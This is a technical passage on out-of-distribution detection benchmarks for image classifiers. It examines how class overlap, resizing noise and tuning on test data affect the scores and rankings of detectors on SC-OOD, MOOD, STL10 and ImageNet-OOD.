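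Several unrelated projects are also called MOOD. One is an OOD detector based on masked image modelling, in which a network learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Another is the Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge, a competition to find anomalies in medical scans. A third is a benchmark in materials science. In a results table, "MOOD" can mean a detector or a benchmark.

### Images of training classes that count as OOD

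Lin and colleagues did not sort any images by class. The SC-OOD counts allow a rough estimate of how many OOD images therefore show a training class. In SC-OOD, 3.6% of the Places365 images showed a CIFAR-10 class. The MOOD suite uses a different set of Places365 images, nine times as large. At the same rate, that set would contain about 11,700 images of CIFAR-10 classes, more than the CIFAR-10 test set contains.

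These images limit the AUROC of a detector that responds only to class. Such a detector can't distinguish a dog in Places365 from a dog in CIFAR-10, so it ranks the pair correctly only half the time. If it ranks all the other images correctly, its AUROC on Places365 is 1 − 0.036 × 0.5, or about 0.98.

The limit is lower for CIFAR-100 because SC-OOD marked 24% of LSUN as showing a CIFAR-100 class. If LSUN-resize contains beds and chairs at the same rate, a perfect detector of new classes would reach only 0.88 on it. LSUN-crop is probably less affected, since a small crop seldom contains a whole bed.

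### Scores on each dataset

The table gives AUROC for two versions of the detector. "Last exit" sends every image through the full network, while "chosen exit" uses the PNG rule.

| OOD dataset | CIFAR-10 as ID, last exit | CIFAR-10 as ID, chosen exit | CIFAR-100 as ID, last exit | CIFAR-100 as ID, chosen exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.03 | 99.79 | 94.51 | 91.34 |
| K-MNIST | 98.44 | 99.86 | 94.16 | 97.17 |
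| Fashion-MNIST | 99.23 | 99.91 | 97.95 | 99.11 |
| LSUN-crop | 98.73 | 99.23 | 94.95 | 96.83 |
| SVHN | 92.82 | 96.49 | 81.26 | 85.88 |
| Textures | 82.33 | 83.32 | 72.66 | 71.69 |
| STL10 | 60.17 | 61.31 | 77.44 | 77.58 |
| Places365 | 86.09 | 86.74 | 75.26 | 75.67 |
| iSUN | 93.84 | 92.96 | 78.63 | 77.84 |
| LSUN-resize | 94.12 | 93.25 | 78.32 | 77.60 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the four simplest datasets are almost solved, and choosing the exit raises AUROC above 99 on all of them. The largest gain from choosing the exit is on SVHN, while iSUN and LSUN-resize get slightly worse. The results are less regular with CIFAR-100. MNIST is the simplest dataset, but the PNG rule lowers its AUROC by three points and raises its FPR95 from 31.03% to 57.70%.

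With CIFAR-10 as ID, the scores Lin and colleagues report suggest that deeper exits suit simple datasets and earlier exits suit complex ones, the opposite of what they conclude. If every image has to use the same exit, the best choice is the fifth for MNIST, the fourth for K-MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the second for iSUN and LSUN-resize. With CIFAR-100 as ID, there is no clear order. Early exits can still be worth using to save computation, because they can be nearly as good as the best exit. On MNIST, with CIFAR-10 as ID, the first exit reached 97.44.

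On some simple datasets, the PNG rule did better than any single exit. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, it reached 96.49, compared with 94.97 for the best single exit. This is probably because PNG size carries information about which dataset an image came from. SVHN's house numbers tend to compress better than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the two often leave at different exits, and the final score depends partly on file size. That helps separate these two datasets, but an in-distribution image, such as a frog against a plain wall, can also make a small file.

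### STL10, where most of the OOD images show known classes

STL10 has by far the lowest score with CIFAR-10 as ID. Stanford's page for the dataset describes it as inspired by CIFAR-10, with larger images of 96 by 96 pixels. The galilai-group documentation lists its classes as airplane, bird, car, cat, deer, dog, horse, monkey, ship and truck. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, lists the same classes except that it has frog instead of monkey and uses "automobile" for "car".

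The STL10 test set has 800 images per class, so 7,200 of its 8,000 images belong to classes that are also in CIFAR-10. The suite labels all of them OOD.

Imagine a detector that responds only to class and ignores style. Its AUROC depends on how it ranks random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one STL10 image. Nine times in ten, the STL10 image shows a CIFAR-10 class, and the detector can do no better than chance. One time in ten it shows a monkey, and a perfect detector always ranks it below the CIFAR-10 image. The expected AUROC is

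$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.55$$

A detector that recognised only the source of each image would score 1.0. A score well above 0.55 is therefore a bad sign if the detector is meant to accept a familiar class from a new source.

The MOOD detector scored 0.613. Even if it ranked every monkey below every CIFAR-10 image, it must have ranked a random STL10 image from the nine shared classes below a random CIFAR-10 image about 57% of the time. The frogs in CIFAR-10, which STL10 lacks, can explain only part of the excess over 50%. If a detector used only class and gave frogs the highest scores, the figure would be 55%. Something other than class must also affect the score, possibly style, the way the images were shrunk, or how the objects are framed. The remaining gap is small, so the detector may be only mildly sensitive to these things.

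FPR95 hardly shows the effect. A detector that judged images only by class and accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images would accept about 95% of images from the nine shared classes and no monkeys, which gives an FPR95 of 85.5%. The MOOD detector's FPR95 of 84.39% is therefore close to what ideal class recognition would produce, although a rate that high would normally look like a failure.

SC-OOD counted none of the CIFAR-10 test images as showing a CIFAR-100 class. By the same standard, the nine classes that STL10 shares with CIFAR-10 are new when CIFAR-100 is ID. A perfect detector of new classes should then score close to 1.0 on STL10, but the MOOD detector scored 0.776. On the other nine datasets, the detector did better with CIFAR-10 as ID than with CIFAR-100. It did worse on STL10, as one would expect if most STL10 images show classes that are in CIFAR-10 but not in CIFAR-100.

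Choi and colleagues found the same reversal with a different network, which they fine-tuned on outlier images. Their detector scored 68.90 on STL10 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 78.20 with CIFAR-100. On each of the other ten datasets, it did better with CIFAR-10, scoring at least 93. The reversal also appeared when they trained on versions of CIFAR with far fewer images in some classes than in others (60.55 with CIFAR-10 and 64.81 with CIFAR-100).

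Choi and colleagues' detector scored 68.90, higher than the MOOD detector's 61.31, which counts as an improvement on the benchmark. But by the same calculation as before, it ranked STL10 images of shared classes below CIFAR-10 images at least 65% of the time. It separated the two datasets better, which may or may not be what a user wants.

Comparing the exits provides weaker evidence. AUROC on STL10 fell from 67.57 at the third exit to 60.17 at the fifth with CIFAR-10 as ID, but rose from 71.85 at the first exit to 77.44 at the fifth with CIFAR-100 as ID. Deeper layers may respond more to class and less to style, which would explain both trends. But with CIFAR-10 as ID, scores on Textures and Places365 also fell between the third and fifth exits, even though few of those images show a CIFAR-10 class.

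### Resizing artefacts

Faulty image preparation can also make datasets distinguishable, even when no class is mislabelled. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) examined two popular OOD datasets, resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet that an earlier team had released. It found artificial noise in both and attributed it to a faulty resizing operation. Nearest-neighbour resizing causes a similar problem in TinyImageNet, where it leaves a grain that affects ODIN and the energy score.

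To show how easy the noise is to detect, Tack and colleagues built a detector without a neural network. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation:

$$TV(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}} \left\| x^{(i)} - x^{(j)} \right\|^2$$

Total variation is low for smooth images and high for grainy ones. The detector compares each image's total variation with the average for the training images, without using any information about its subject, and treats a large difference in either direction as a sign of OOD data.

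With CIFAR-10 as ID, this detector reached an AUROC of 95.70 on the resized LSUN images and 90.53 on the resized ImageNet images. When Tack and colleagues remade both datasets with a standard resizing function, the detector's AUROC fell to 44.13 and 52.76, close to chance.

The noise also affected trained detectors, some much more than others. All scores in the table are AUROC with CIFAR-10 as ID. The third row shows a network trained without class labels to predict how an image had been rotated and shifted. CSI, the paper's own method, learns to distinguish each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself. Its row shows the version trained without labels.

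| Detector | LSUN, faulty resizing | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, faulty resizing | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation only | 95.70 | 44.13 | 90.53 | 52.76 |
| MSP | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| CSI | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |

On the faulty images, counting differences between pixels worked better than the MSP of a trained classifier. The fault also changed the ranking of methods, since rotation and shift prediction beat MSP on both faulty datasets but scored below it on both fixed ones. MSP's score fell by only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet once the images were fixed, so the noise had contributed little to it.

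The fixed datasets contain different pictures from the faulty ones. For LSUN, Tack and colleagues drew 1,000 training images from each of the ten scene classes, so the subjects should be similar. For ImageNet, they drew from a 30-class subset and left out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, such as airliner. The LSUN comparison is therefore the better test of resizing.

A network can use this noise as a shortcut. The filters in its first layers respond to contrasts between neighbouring pixels, so grainy images produce patterns there that smooth training photographs rarely do. This difference can carry through to the features and logits that a detector uses. The detector then flags a bedroom image because it is grainy. It may also flag a grainy photograph of a dog, and it has to rely on other differences when the bedroom image is resized cleanly.

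The LSUN-resize images in the MOOD suite probably have the same fault. Lin and colleagues say only that they downsampled each LSUN image, but one of them, Yixuan Li, also co-wrote the ODIN paper, whose team released the files that Tack and colleagues criticised. The file sizes are also consistent with this fault, since noise compresses badly and LSUN-resize has the largest PNG files in the suite. The iSUN files are almost as large, so they may share the problem, although Tack and colleagues did not test them. If so, part of what the suite treats as high complexity is noise from resizing.

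This would help explain why, with CIFAR-10 as ID, the MOOD detector scored about 93 on iSUN and LSUN-resize but only 86.74 on Places365, which also shows scenes. Training-class images in Places365 should lower a class-only detector's score by less than two points, so they would explain only part of the gap. The same explanation would also fit the second exit being the best single exit for iSUN and LSUN-resize, since an early layer can detect pixel noise. With CIFAR-100 as ID, however, the gap to Places365 is only about two points and the best exits are deeper, so any shortcut must have been less useful there.

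Choi and colleagues tested the same fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on SC-OOD's LSUN images and on LSUN-resize. With Outlier Exposure, FPR95 was 16.43% on the SC-OOD version and 6.46% on LSUN-resize. With their own additions to the training, it was 9.02% and 3.33%. SC-OOD moved only two LSUN images to the ID side for CIFAR-10, so sorting by class can't account for the difference. It probably comes from how each benchmark prepared its images.

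## The same detectors scored on SC-OOD and MOOD

Choi and colleagues tested one set of classifiers on both benchmarks, so their results show how much a detector's ranking depends on the benchmark. Their paper first appeared in August 2023 as *Three Factors to Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2023). The scores below come from a later revision, which has a different title.

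They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and scored each one on three suites: SC-OOD with its six datasets, the eleven-dataset version of MOOD, and SYN, which has three kinds of synthetic noise. SYN contains no recognisable objects, so it can't test whether a detector accepts a familiar class from a new source. Their version of SC-OOD may not fully test this either. They say they excluded images related to the training classes from the OOD data, but not whether they moved those images to the ID test set, as in the original, or dropped them.

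### Three additions to Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure usually lowers classification accuracy somewhat, and Choi and colleagues wanted to reduce that drop. They start from a trained classifier and fine-tune it for ten epochs with outlier images, making three changes. Self-knowledge distillation trains the network to keep its predictions close to those of the original classifier. Semi-hard outlier sampling uses only outliers that are fairly difficult to tell from the training data. For CIFAR-10, these are roughly the outliers between the 75th and 95th percentiles of difficulty. The hardest ones are skipped because many look like real CIFAR-10 images. The third change, a contrastive loss, pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes other classes and the outliers away.

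With CIFAR-10, the full combination lowered the mean FPR95 on SC-OOD from 18.82% for plain Outlier Exposure to 13.81% and raised accuracy slightly, from 93.12% to 93.38%. With CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 from 53.38% to 43.16%, but accuracy also fell, from 73.86% to 73.13%.

### Where the rankings change

The table gives the mean AUROC over each suite for eight of the sixteen entries in the comparison. "Combined method" means Outlier Exposure with the three additions. EnergyOE also fine-tunes on outliers, but trains the energy score directly. WOOD also trains on outlier images, here using 10% of those available. The methods in the last four rows apply a score to a classifier trained without outliers.

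| Method | CIFAR-10, SC-OOD | CIFAR-10, MOOD | CIFAR-100, SC-OOD | CIFAR-100, MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyOE | 96.81 | 95.26 | 86.07 | 89.05 |
| Combined method | 96.70 | 95.46 | 85.59 | 88.64 |
| Outlier Exposure | 95.41 | 94.79 | 81.96 | 85.75 |
| WOOD (10%) | 94.23 | 95.43 | 83.14 | 89.03 |
| kNN | 91.67 | 91.78 | 79.13 | 79.90 |
| ReAct | 91.56 | 92.71 | 80.90 | 86.63 |
| Energy | 91.55 | 92.72 | 79.78 | 84.34 |
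| MSP | 89.25 | 89.53 | 76.14 | 78.12 |

With CIFAR-10, WOOD trails Outlier Exposure by 1.18 points on SC-OOD and leads it by 0.64 on MOOD. With CIFAR-100, ReAct trails Outlier Exposure by 1.06 points on SC-OOD and leads it by 0.88 on MOOD. Both reversals also appear in FPR95 and AUPR, although WOOD's AUPR lead on MOOD is under a tenth of a point. ReAct and energy also swap places with CIFAR-10, but they are effectively tied, with a difference of only 0.01 on each suite.

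With CIFAR-100, WOOD leads Outlier Exposure by 1.18 points on SC-OOD and 3.28 on MOOD. So moving from SC-OOD to MOOD improves WOOD's score relative to Outlier Exposure by about two points whichever dataset the classifier was trained on, but this reverses their order only where the two methods start close together. With CIFAR-10, ReAct also narrows its gap to Outlier Exposure, by 1.77 points, but it starts too far behind to overtake it.

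Not every change between the benchmarks is this regular. Whether kNN does better against energy on SC-OOD or on MOOD depends on the training set. With CIFAR-10 and with CIFAR-100, kNN does worse relative to energy on MOOD than on SC-OOD. With the long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others, kNN trails energy on SC-OOD (62.91 against 64.08) but leads on MOOD (72.14 against 69.66).

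The choice of metric can matter more than the choice of suite. With CIFAR-10 on SC-OOD, kNN has the best AUROC of the four methods in the bottom half of the table but by far the worst FPR95, at 47.45% compared with 29.07% for energy and 31.32% for MSP.

### How closely the two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on this. It is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With $n$ methods, and $d_i$ the difference between method $i$'s two ranks, the formula for rankings without ties is

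$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With CIFAR-10, among the eight methods in the table, WOOD moves from fourth to second, EnergyOE from first to third, kNN from fifth to seventh and energy from seventh to fifth. The combined method and Outlier Exposure each move one place. The squared rank differences sum to 18, so Spearman's $\rho$ = 1 − 108/504 = 0.79. With CIFAR-100, $\rho$ is 0.95.

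Using all sixteen entries gives similar figures, 0.82 with CIFAR-10 and 0.94 with CIFAR-100. The other eight entries are EnergyOE with the combined additions; OECC, a third outlier method, with and without the additions; Outlier Exposure and EnergyOE trained from scratch; WOOD with all the outlier images; and two versions of NTOM, another outlier method. Several entries are variants of one method, so they provide much less evidence than sixteen independent detectors would.

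Much of the 0.82 correlation comes from the methods that never saw outliers, which are near the bottom on both suites. Ten entries, all trained on outliers, score above 93 on both suites with CIFAR-10. Someone choosing a detector from this comparison would probably choose among those ten, but the correlation among them is only 0.36. The two WOOD entries are near the top on MOOD but at the bottom of the ten on SC-OOD, and removing them raises the correlation to 0.95.

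### Tracing the differences to datasets

Choi and colleagues report per-dataset scores only for Outlier Exposure and the combined method. The combined method beats Outlier Exposure on every suite mean in the table, so every reversal involves at least one method without per-dataset scores. The suite means still rule out some explanations for the reversals.

Both suites include Textures, SVHN, the other CIFAR dataset and Places365, though they use different selections of Places365 images. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the combined method's AUROC on these shared datasets is nearly the same in both suites. It scores 98.70 on Textures in both, and 96.95 and 96.71 on the two versions of Places365. If the same holds for WOOD and Outlier Exposure, the reversal must come from the datasets that only one suite contains, or from the weight each mean gives the shared ones. The shared datasets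 make up two-thirds of the SC-OOD mean but just over a third of the MOOD mean.

Summed over the datasets, WOOD is 7.08 points behind Outlier Exposure on SC-OOD and 7.04 ahead on MOOD. At least two accounts fit these totals. WOOD could be two points better on each of the seven datasets found only in MOOD, level on TinyImageNet and LSUN, and slightly worse on the shared datasets. Or it could be level on those seven, about seven points worse on both TinyImageNet and LSUN, and slightly better on the shared datasets. The two accounts have quite different implications for a user, but the published means are not enough to distinguish them.

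A third possibility is that WOOD's lead on MOOD comes from STL10, where nine of the ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. Outlier Exposure already has an FPR95 below 11% on each of the other six datasets that only MOOD contains, so STL10 leaves by far the most room for improvement. Scoring seven points higher on STL10 would be enough to produce the whole lead, but much of that gain would have to come from flagging objects from CIFAR-10 classes as out-of-distribution.

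STL10 also affects which suite looks harder. With CIFAR-10, the combined method's mean AUROC is 96.70 on SC-OOD and 95.46 on MOOD, so MOOD appears harder. But the method scored only 68.90 on STL10. Without that dataset, its MOOD mean would be 98.1, and MOOD would look easier than SC-OOD.

The LSUN scores with CIFAR-100 provide the clearest sign of what sorting images by class does. Outlier Exposure's FPR95 was 48.00% on the SC-OOD version and 61.82% on LSUN-resize. With CIFAR-10 the difference ran the other way, probably because of image preparation. For CIFAR-100, SC-OOD takes 24.3% of the LSUN images off the OOD side, while MOOD leaves such images in. If a detector accepts 95% of them and 48% of the rest, its overall FPR95 is

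$$0.243 \times 95\% + 0.757 \times 48\% \approx 59\%$$

which is close to the observed 61.82%. The same calculation for the combined method, which had 37.48% on the SC-OOD version, predicts 51%, and the observed figure is 49.72%. The match may be partly luck. It assumes that the detector treats beds in LSUN as it treats beds in CIFAR-100, and it ignores the noise that probably comes from faulty resizing. Still, familiar objects counted as OOD could account for nearly all of the difference.

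Sorting explains less of the difference on Places365. With CIFAR-100, the combined method's AUROC drops from 88.64 on the SC-OOD version to 82.67 on the MOOD version. SC-OOD marked about 7% of its Places365 images as showing a training class. If the detector ranked those images no better than chance, AUROC would fall by about three points, half of the actual drop. The rest must come from something else, such as differences in how each suite selected or prepared its images.

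Comparing the suite means therefore can't isolate semantic shift. The suites differ in whether their images were sorted by class, but MOOD also adds greyscale images of digits and clothing, leaves out TinyImageNet and prepares its scene photographs differently. Isolating the effect of sorting would require scoring the same images twice, once labelled by source and once by class.

### Whether other groups find the same thing

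All of these scores come from one group, and nearly all come from one architecture. The exception is a WideResNet that Choi and colleagues tested on the long-tailed versions of CIFAR, reporting SC-OOD but not MOOD.

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) also found that rankings depend on the datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, they compared MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, leaving out pairs with overlapping classes. No method was best on every pair. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the classifier was trained on all the data, but on only 3 when it was trained on a tenth of it.

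They also built two small artificial datasets that show why a reversal can happen even when the code and labels are correct. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. MSP becomes more confident further from the boundary, so its AUROC is 0%, while a detector that measures distance to the training data gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray training points. MSP gets 100% and the distance-based detector gets 32.5%. A suite's mean AUROC depends partly on how many of its datasets resemble each case.

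In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods and found no single winner. With CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18, Outlier Exposure beat the energy score by more than seven AUROC points on the near-OOD datasets (88.30 against 80.91) but by less than two on the far-OOD ones (81.41 against 79.77). That fits Outlier Exposure's weaker position on MOOD, which is mostly far-OOD. The two tests aren't quite the same, because the outlier training images in OpenOOD came from ImageNet classes and so resemble the near-OOD TinyImageNet images more than the far-OOD digits and textures.

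Zhang and colleagues' results for kNN are harder to reconcile with those of Choi and colleagues. With CIFAR-100, kNN scored 82.40 on the far-OOD datasets and beat both energy and Outlier Exposure, but on MOOD it is well below both. The far-OOD datasets were MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365, all of which are also in MOOD. The difference may come from the extra datasets in MOOD, or the two groups' training settings may have produced networks with different feature spaces.

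Detector rankings on small images also may not hold on larger ones. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found kNN ahead of ReAct on both near-OOD and far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, with larger images and a ResNet-50, ReAct led by 77.38 to 71.10 on near-OOD data and by 93.67 to 90.18 on far-OOD data.

### Tuning against a benchmark

The choice of benchmark also influenced the design of the combined method. Choi and colleagues tried adding semi-hard outlier sampling to EnergyOE and to Balanced EnergyOE, a related method for long-tailed data. In some cases the sampling lowered scores on SC-OOD and raised them on MOOD, and they left it out of those cases. They therefore use no sampling for EnergyOE with CIFAR-100, where the remaining additions improve AUROC on SC-OOD from 86.07 to 86.38 and leave the MOOD score at 89.05. If they had favoured MOOD, they would have kept the sampling in those cases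 and could have reported a larger improvement on MOOD.

They also chose most of their other settings using detection results. They searched 36 combinations of starting point and width for the band of outliers, and six weights for the contrastive loss, and kept the values with the best OOD detection performance. They tuned ReAct and kNN the same way, choosing among five activation caps and six values of k by AUROC. They don't describe a separate set of OOD images for making these choices. If they used the test datasets, the reported scores show how well each method does when it can be tuned with advance knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs.

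Averaging over eight training runs removes most of the luck from such a search, but not the advantage of adapting to particular datasets. This advantage probably didn't cause ReAct's reversal by itself. The classifier's accuracy with ReAct on CIFAR-100 is 74.79% in both the SC-OOD and MOOD results, and because the cap affects accuracy, both means probably come from the same cap.

Tuning also makes it harder to tell how much the new ideas contribute. Choi and colleagues weight the outlier term in the training loss at 0.5 for the Outlier Exposure baseline and 5 for the combined method. In their ablation with CIFAR-100, giving plain Outlier Exposure the higher weight lowers its mean FPR95 on SC-OOD from 53.38% to 48.63%, nearly half of the combined method's total improvement. It also lowers accuracy by 1.7 points, part of which the combined method recovers. With CIFAR-10, the higher weight alone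 provides about a quarter of the improvement.

Tuning methods on OOD images can change which one scores higher. In Tajwar and colleagues' comparison with a tenth of the training data, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 7 of the 16 pairs without such tuning and on 10 with it. MSP has nothing to tune, so the change came entirely from Mahalanobis.

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) documents the same problem in visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures. The VQA-CP benchmark had no validation set, and many researchers used its test set to choose their settings. These choices greatly affected accuracy on yes/no and number questions. The paper argues that the danger is greater with OOD tests than with ordinary ones, because the settings that suit the test data are likely to differ from those that suit the training data. Methods tuned this way can score higher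 by using information about conditions that the benchmark is meant to treat as unknown.

Zhang and colleagues reserve some OOD images for tuning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they set aside 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the OOD test data. This prevents researchers from tuning on the test classes. But TinyImageNet also supplies one of the test datasets, so the reserved images are more informative about that dataset than about SVHN or MNIST.

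The alternative is to tune without any real OOD images. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) finds no earlier formal treatment of this problem and no systematic comparison of the improvised solutions. One solution alters ID images slightly, in the direction that most confuses the classifier, and treats the results as OOD, but the size of the alteration is another setting to tune. The paper's own method repeatedly draws simulated ID and OOD sets and picks the detector settings that work best across them.

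## ImageNet-OOD: testing new classes with little change of style

SC-OOD and MOOD differ in too many ways for their scores to separate the two shifts. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to vary one shift at a time. Their dataset, ImageNet-OOD, contains new classes in photographs that look much like those in ImageNet-1K, the in-distribution data. They also used three existing datasets that keep ImageNet's classes but change how the pictures look.

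A test of new classes only works if the classes really are new, and many of the earlier ImageNet benchmarks failed on this point.

### How many OOD images show ImageNet classes

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of the commonly used OOD datasets for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives most of their results.

| OOD dataset | What it contains | Images showing an ImageNet class |
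|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 Places365 categories | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from ImageNet-1K in WordNet | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to ImageNet-1K in WordNet | 41.6% |
| C-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a classifier | 20.2% |
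| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that people labelled as OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the larger percentages could be off by about five points. Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of the count.

Some of the overlap is in the class names, such as the hayfield class in Places and the hay class in ImageNet. The rest is visible only in the pictures, such as the many "striped" images in Textures that show zebras. SC-OOD's class sorting dealt with the same two problems for CIFAR.

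These images penalise good classifiers. One photograph of a flying fox, for example, has oranges in the background. A vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, confidently recognised the oranges, so the benchmark counted an error. A weaker network mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted a correct detection. The overlap can also hide differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the affected images from Species, FPR95 improved by 25.6% for MSP and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score.

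They then built a dataset, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image themselves, with the ViT's top five predictions shown to remind them of the ImageNet classes. More than half of the NINCO classes come from Species, and others from food photographs, a nursing-home dataset and websites such as Flickr. Yang and colleagues object that images from such sources may differ from ImageNet in style as well as in class.

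### Choosing 637 new classes

To keep the style constant, Yang and colleagues took their images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. They spent most of their effort removing classes that overlap with the original 1,000.

To build ImageNet-OOD, the researchers removed every class above or below an ImageNet-1K class in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the ImageNet-1K class ice cream. They also removed the classes below "organism", because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. "Herbivore", for example, contains pictures of cattle but isn't linked to them. This left 5,074 candidates, too many to compare with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they considered only classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet class, as a food processor does with a microwave. That left 13,831 pairs to check. From these they picked 1,000 classes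 that a person could tell apart from the ImageNet classes they were paired with, which ruled out pairs such as violin and viola.

Another filter deals with how general a classifier's categories are. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat is then a new class by name but arguably just an unusual animal. To avoid such cases, Yang and colleagues found the most general WordNet categories that would still separate the ImageNet classes and excluded new classes that fell inside them. Finally, they inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet in a network's feature space and removed ambiguous images and classes. The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including anvils, large machinery such as power shovels, and many cooked dishes.

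ImageNet-OOD was cleaned less thoroughly than NINCO, because nobody checked most of its images individually. For instance, photographs of omelets and risotto often include a plate, which Bitterwolf and colleagues count as an ImageNet object. Nobody has published an error rate for ImageNet-OOD. The dataset also has no animals, so it can't test whether a detector would flag an unfamiliar species, as much of NINCO does.

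The opposite condition uses three datasets. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 sketches covering all 1,000 classes.

### Almost no gain over MSP on new classes

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. Besides detectors already described, they included Max-Logit, Max-Cosine, ViM and ASH-B. Max-Logit uses the largest raw logit, and Max-Cosine uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features differ from those of the training images. ASH-B discards most of a late layer's activations before scoring.

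The table gives AUROC averaged over the 13 networks. In the last three columns, the restyled or corrupted images count as ID and ImageNet-OOD counts as OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-C vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
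| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| kNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O and ViM beats it by 4.3, but both gains disappear on ImageNet-OOD. The largest gain over MSP there is 0.9 points, for Max-Cosine, although the paper's caption gives it as 0.7.

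Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to covariate shift in OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from another source. That is plausible, but the two datasets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD is harder even for MSP, so some of the lost advantage could come from classes that are harder to distinguish.

The small gain that remains may not be useful either. Yang and colleagues split the ImageNet test images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Against ImageNet-OOD, Max-Logit was slightly worse than MSP on the correctly labelled images (86.3 against 86.9) and much better on the mislabelled ones (61.8 against 54.7). At an accuracy of 76%, about right for a ResNet-50, the overall change would be

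$$0.76 \times (86.3 - 86.9) + 0.24 \times (61.8 - 54.7) \approx 1.2$$

The whole improvement therefore comes from accepting more misclassified ImageNet images. Anyone who thinks a detector should catch the classifier's errors would consider this a worse result.

### Stronger reactions to a changed style

MSP has the highest AUROC in each of the last three columns, so it is the least likely of the nine to rank a familiar object in a new style below a new object. It still does no better than chance on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

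A low score in these columns can come from poor detection of new classes or from the change in style. ReAct, Mahalanobis and kNN do badly partly because they detect the new classes poorly. Energy is more informative, because it matches MSP on ImageNet-OOD (79.9 against 79.8) but falls nine points behind when ImageNet-R replaces ordinary ImageNet photographs. The change in style must account for most of that gap.

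Classifiers also make more mistakes on drawings and blurred photographs, so a detector might just be flagging images that the network misclassifies. To test this, Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Correct ImageNet images rejected | Correct ImageNet-C images rejected | Correct ImageNet-R images rejected |
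|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Max-Logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |

The paper's most convincing evidence comes from objects that the classifier recognised. The newer detectors rejected many more of the restyled ones than MSP did, but rejected ordinary photographs about as often as MSP.

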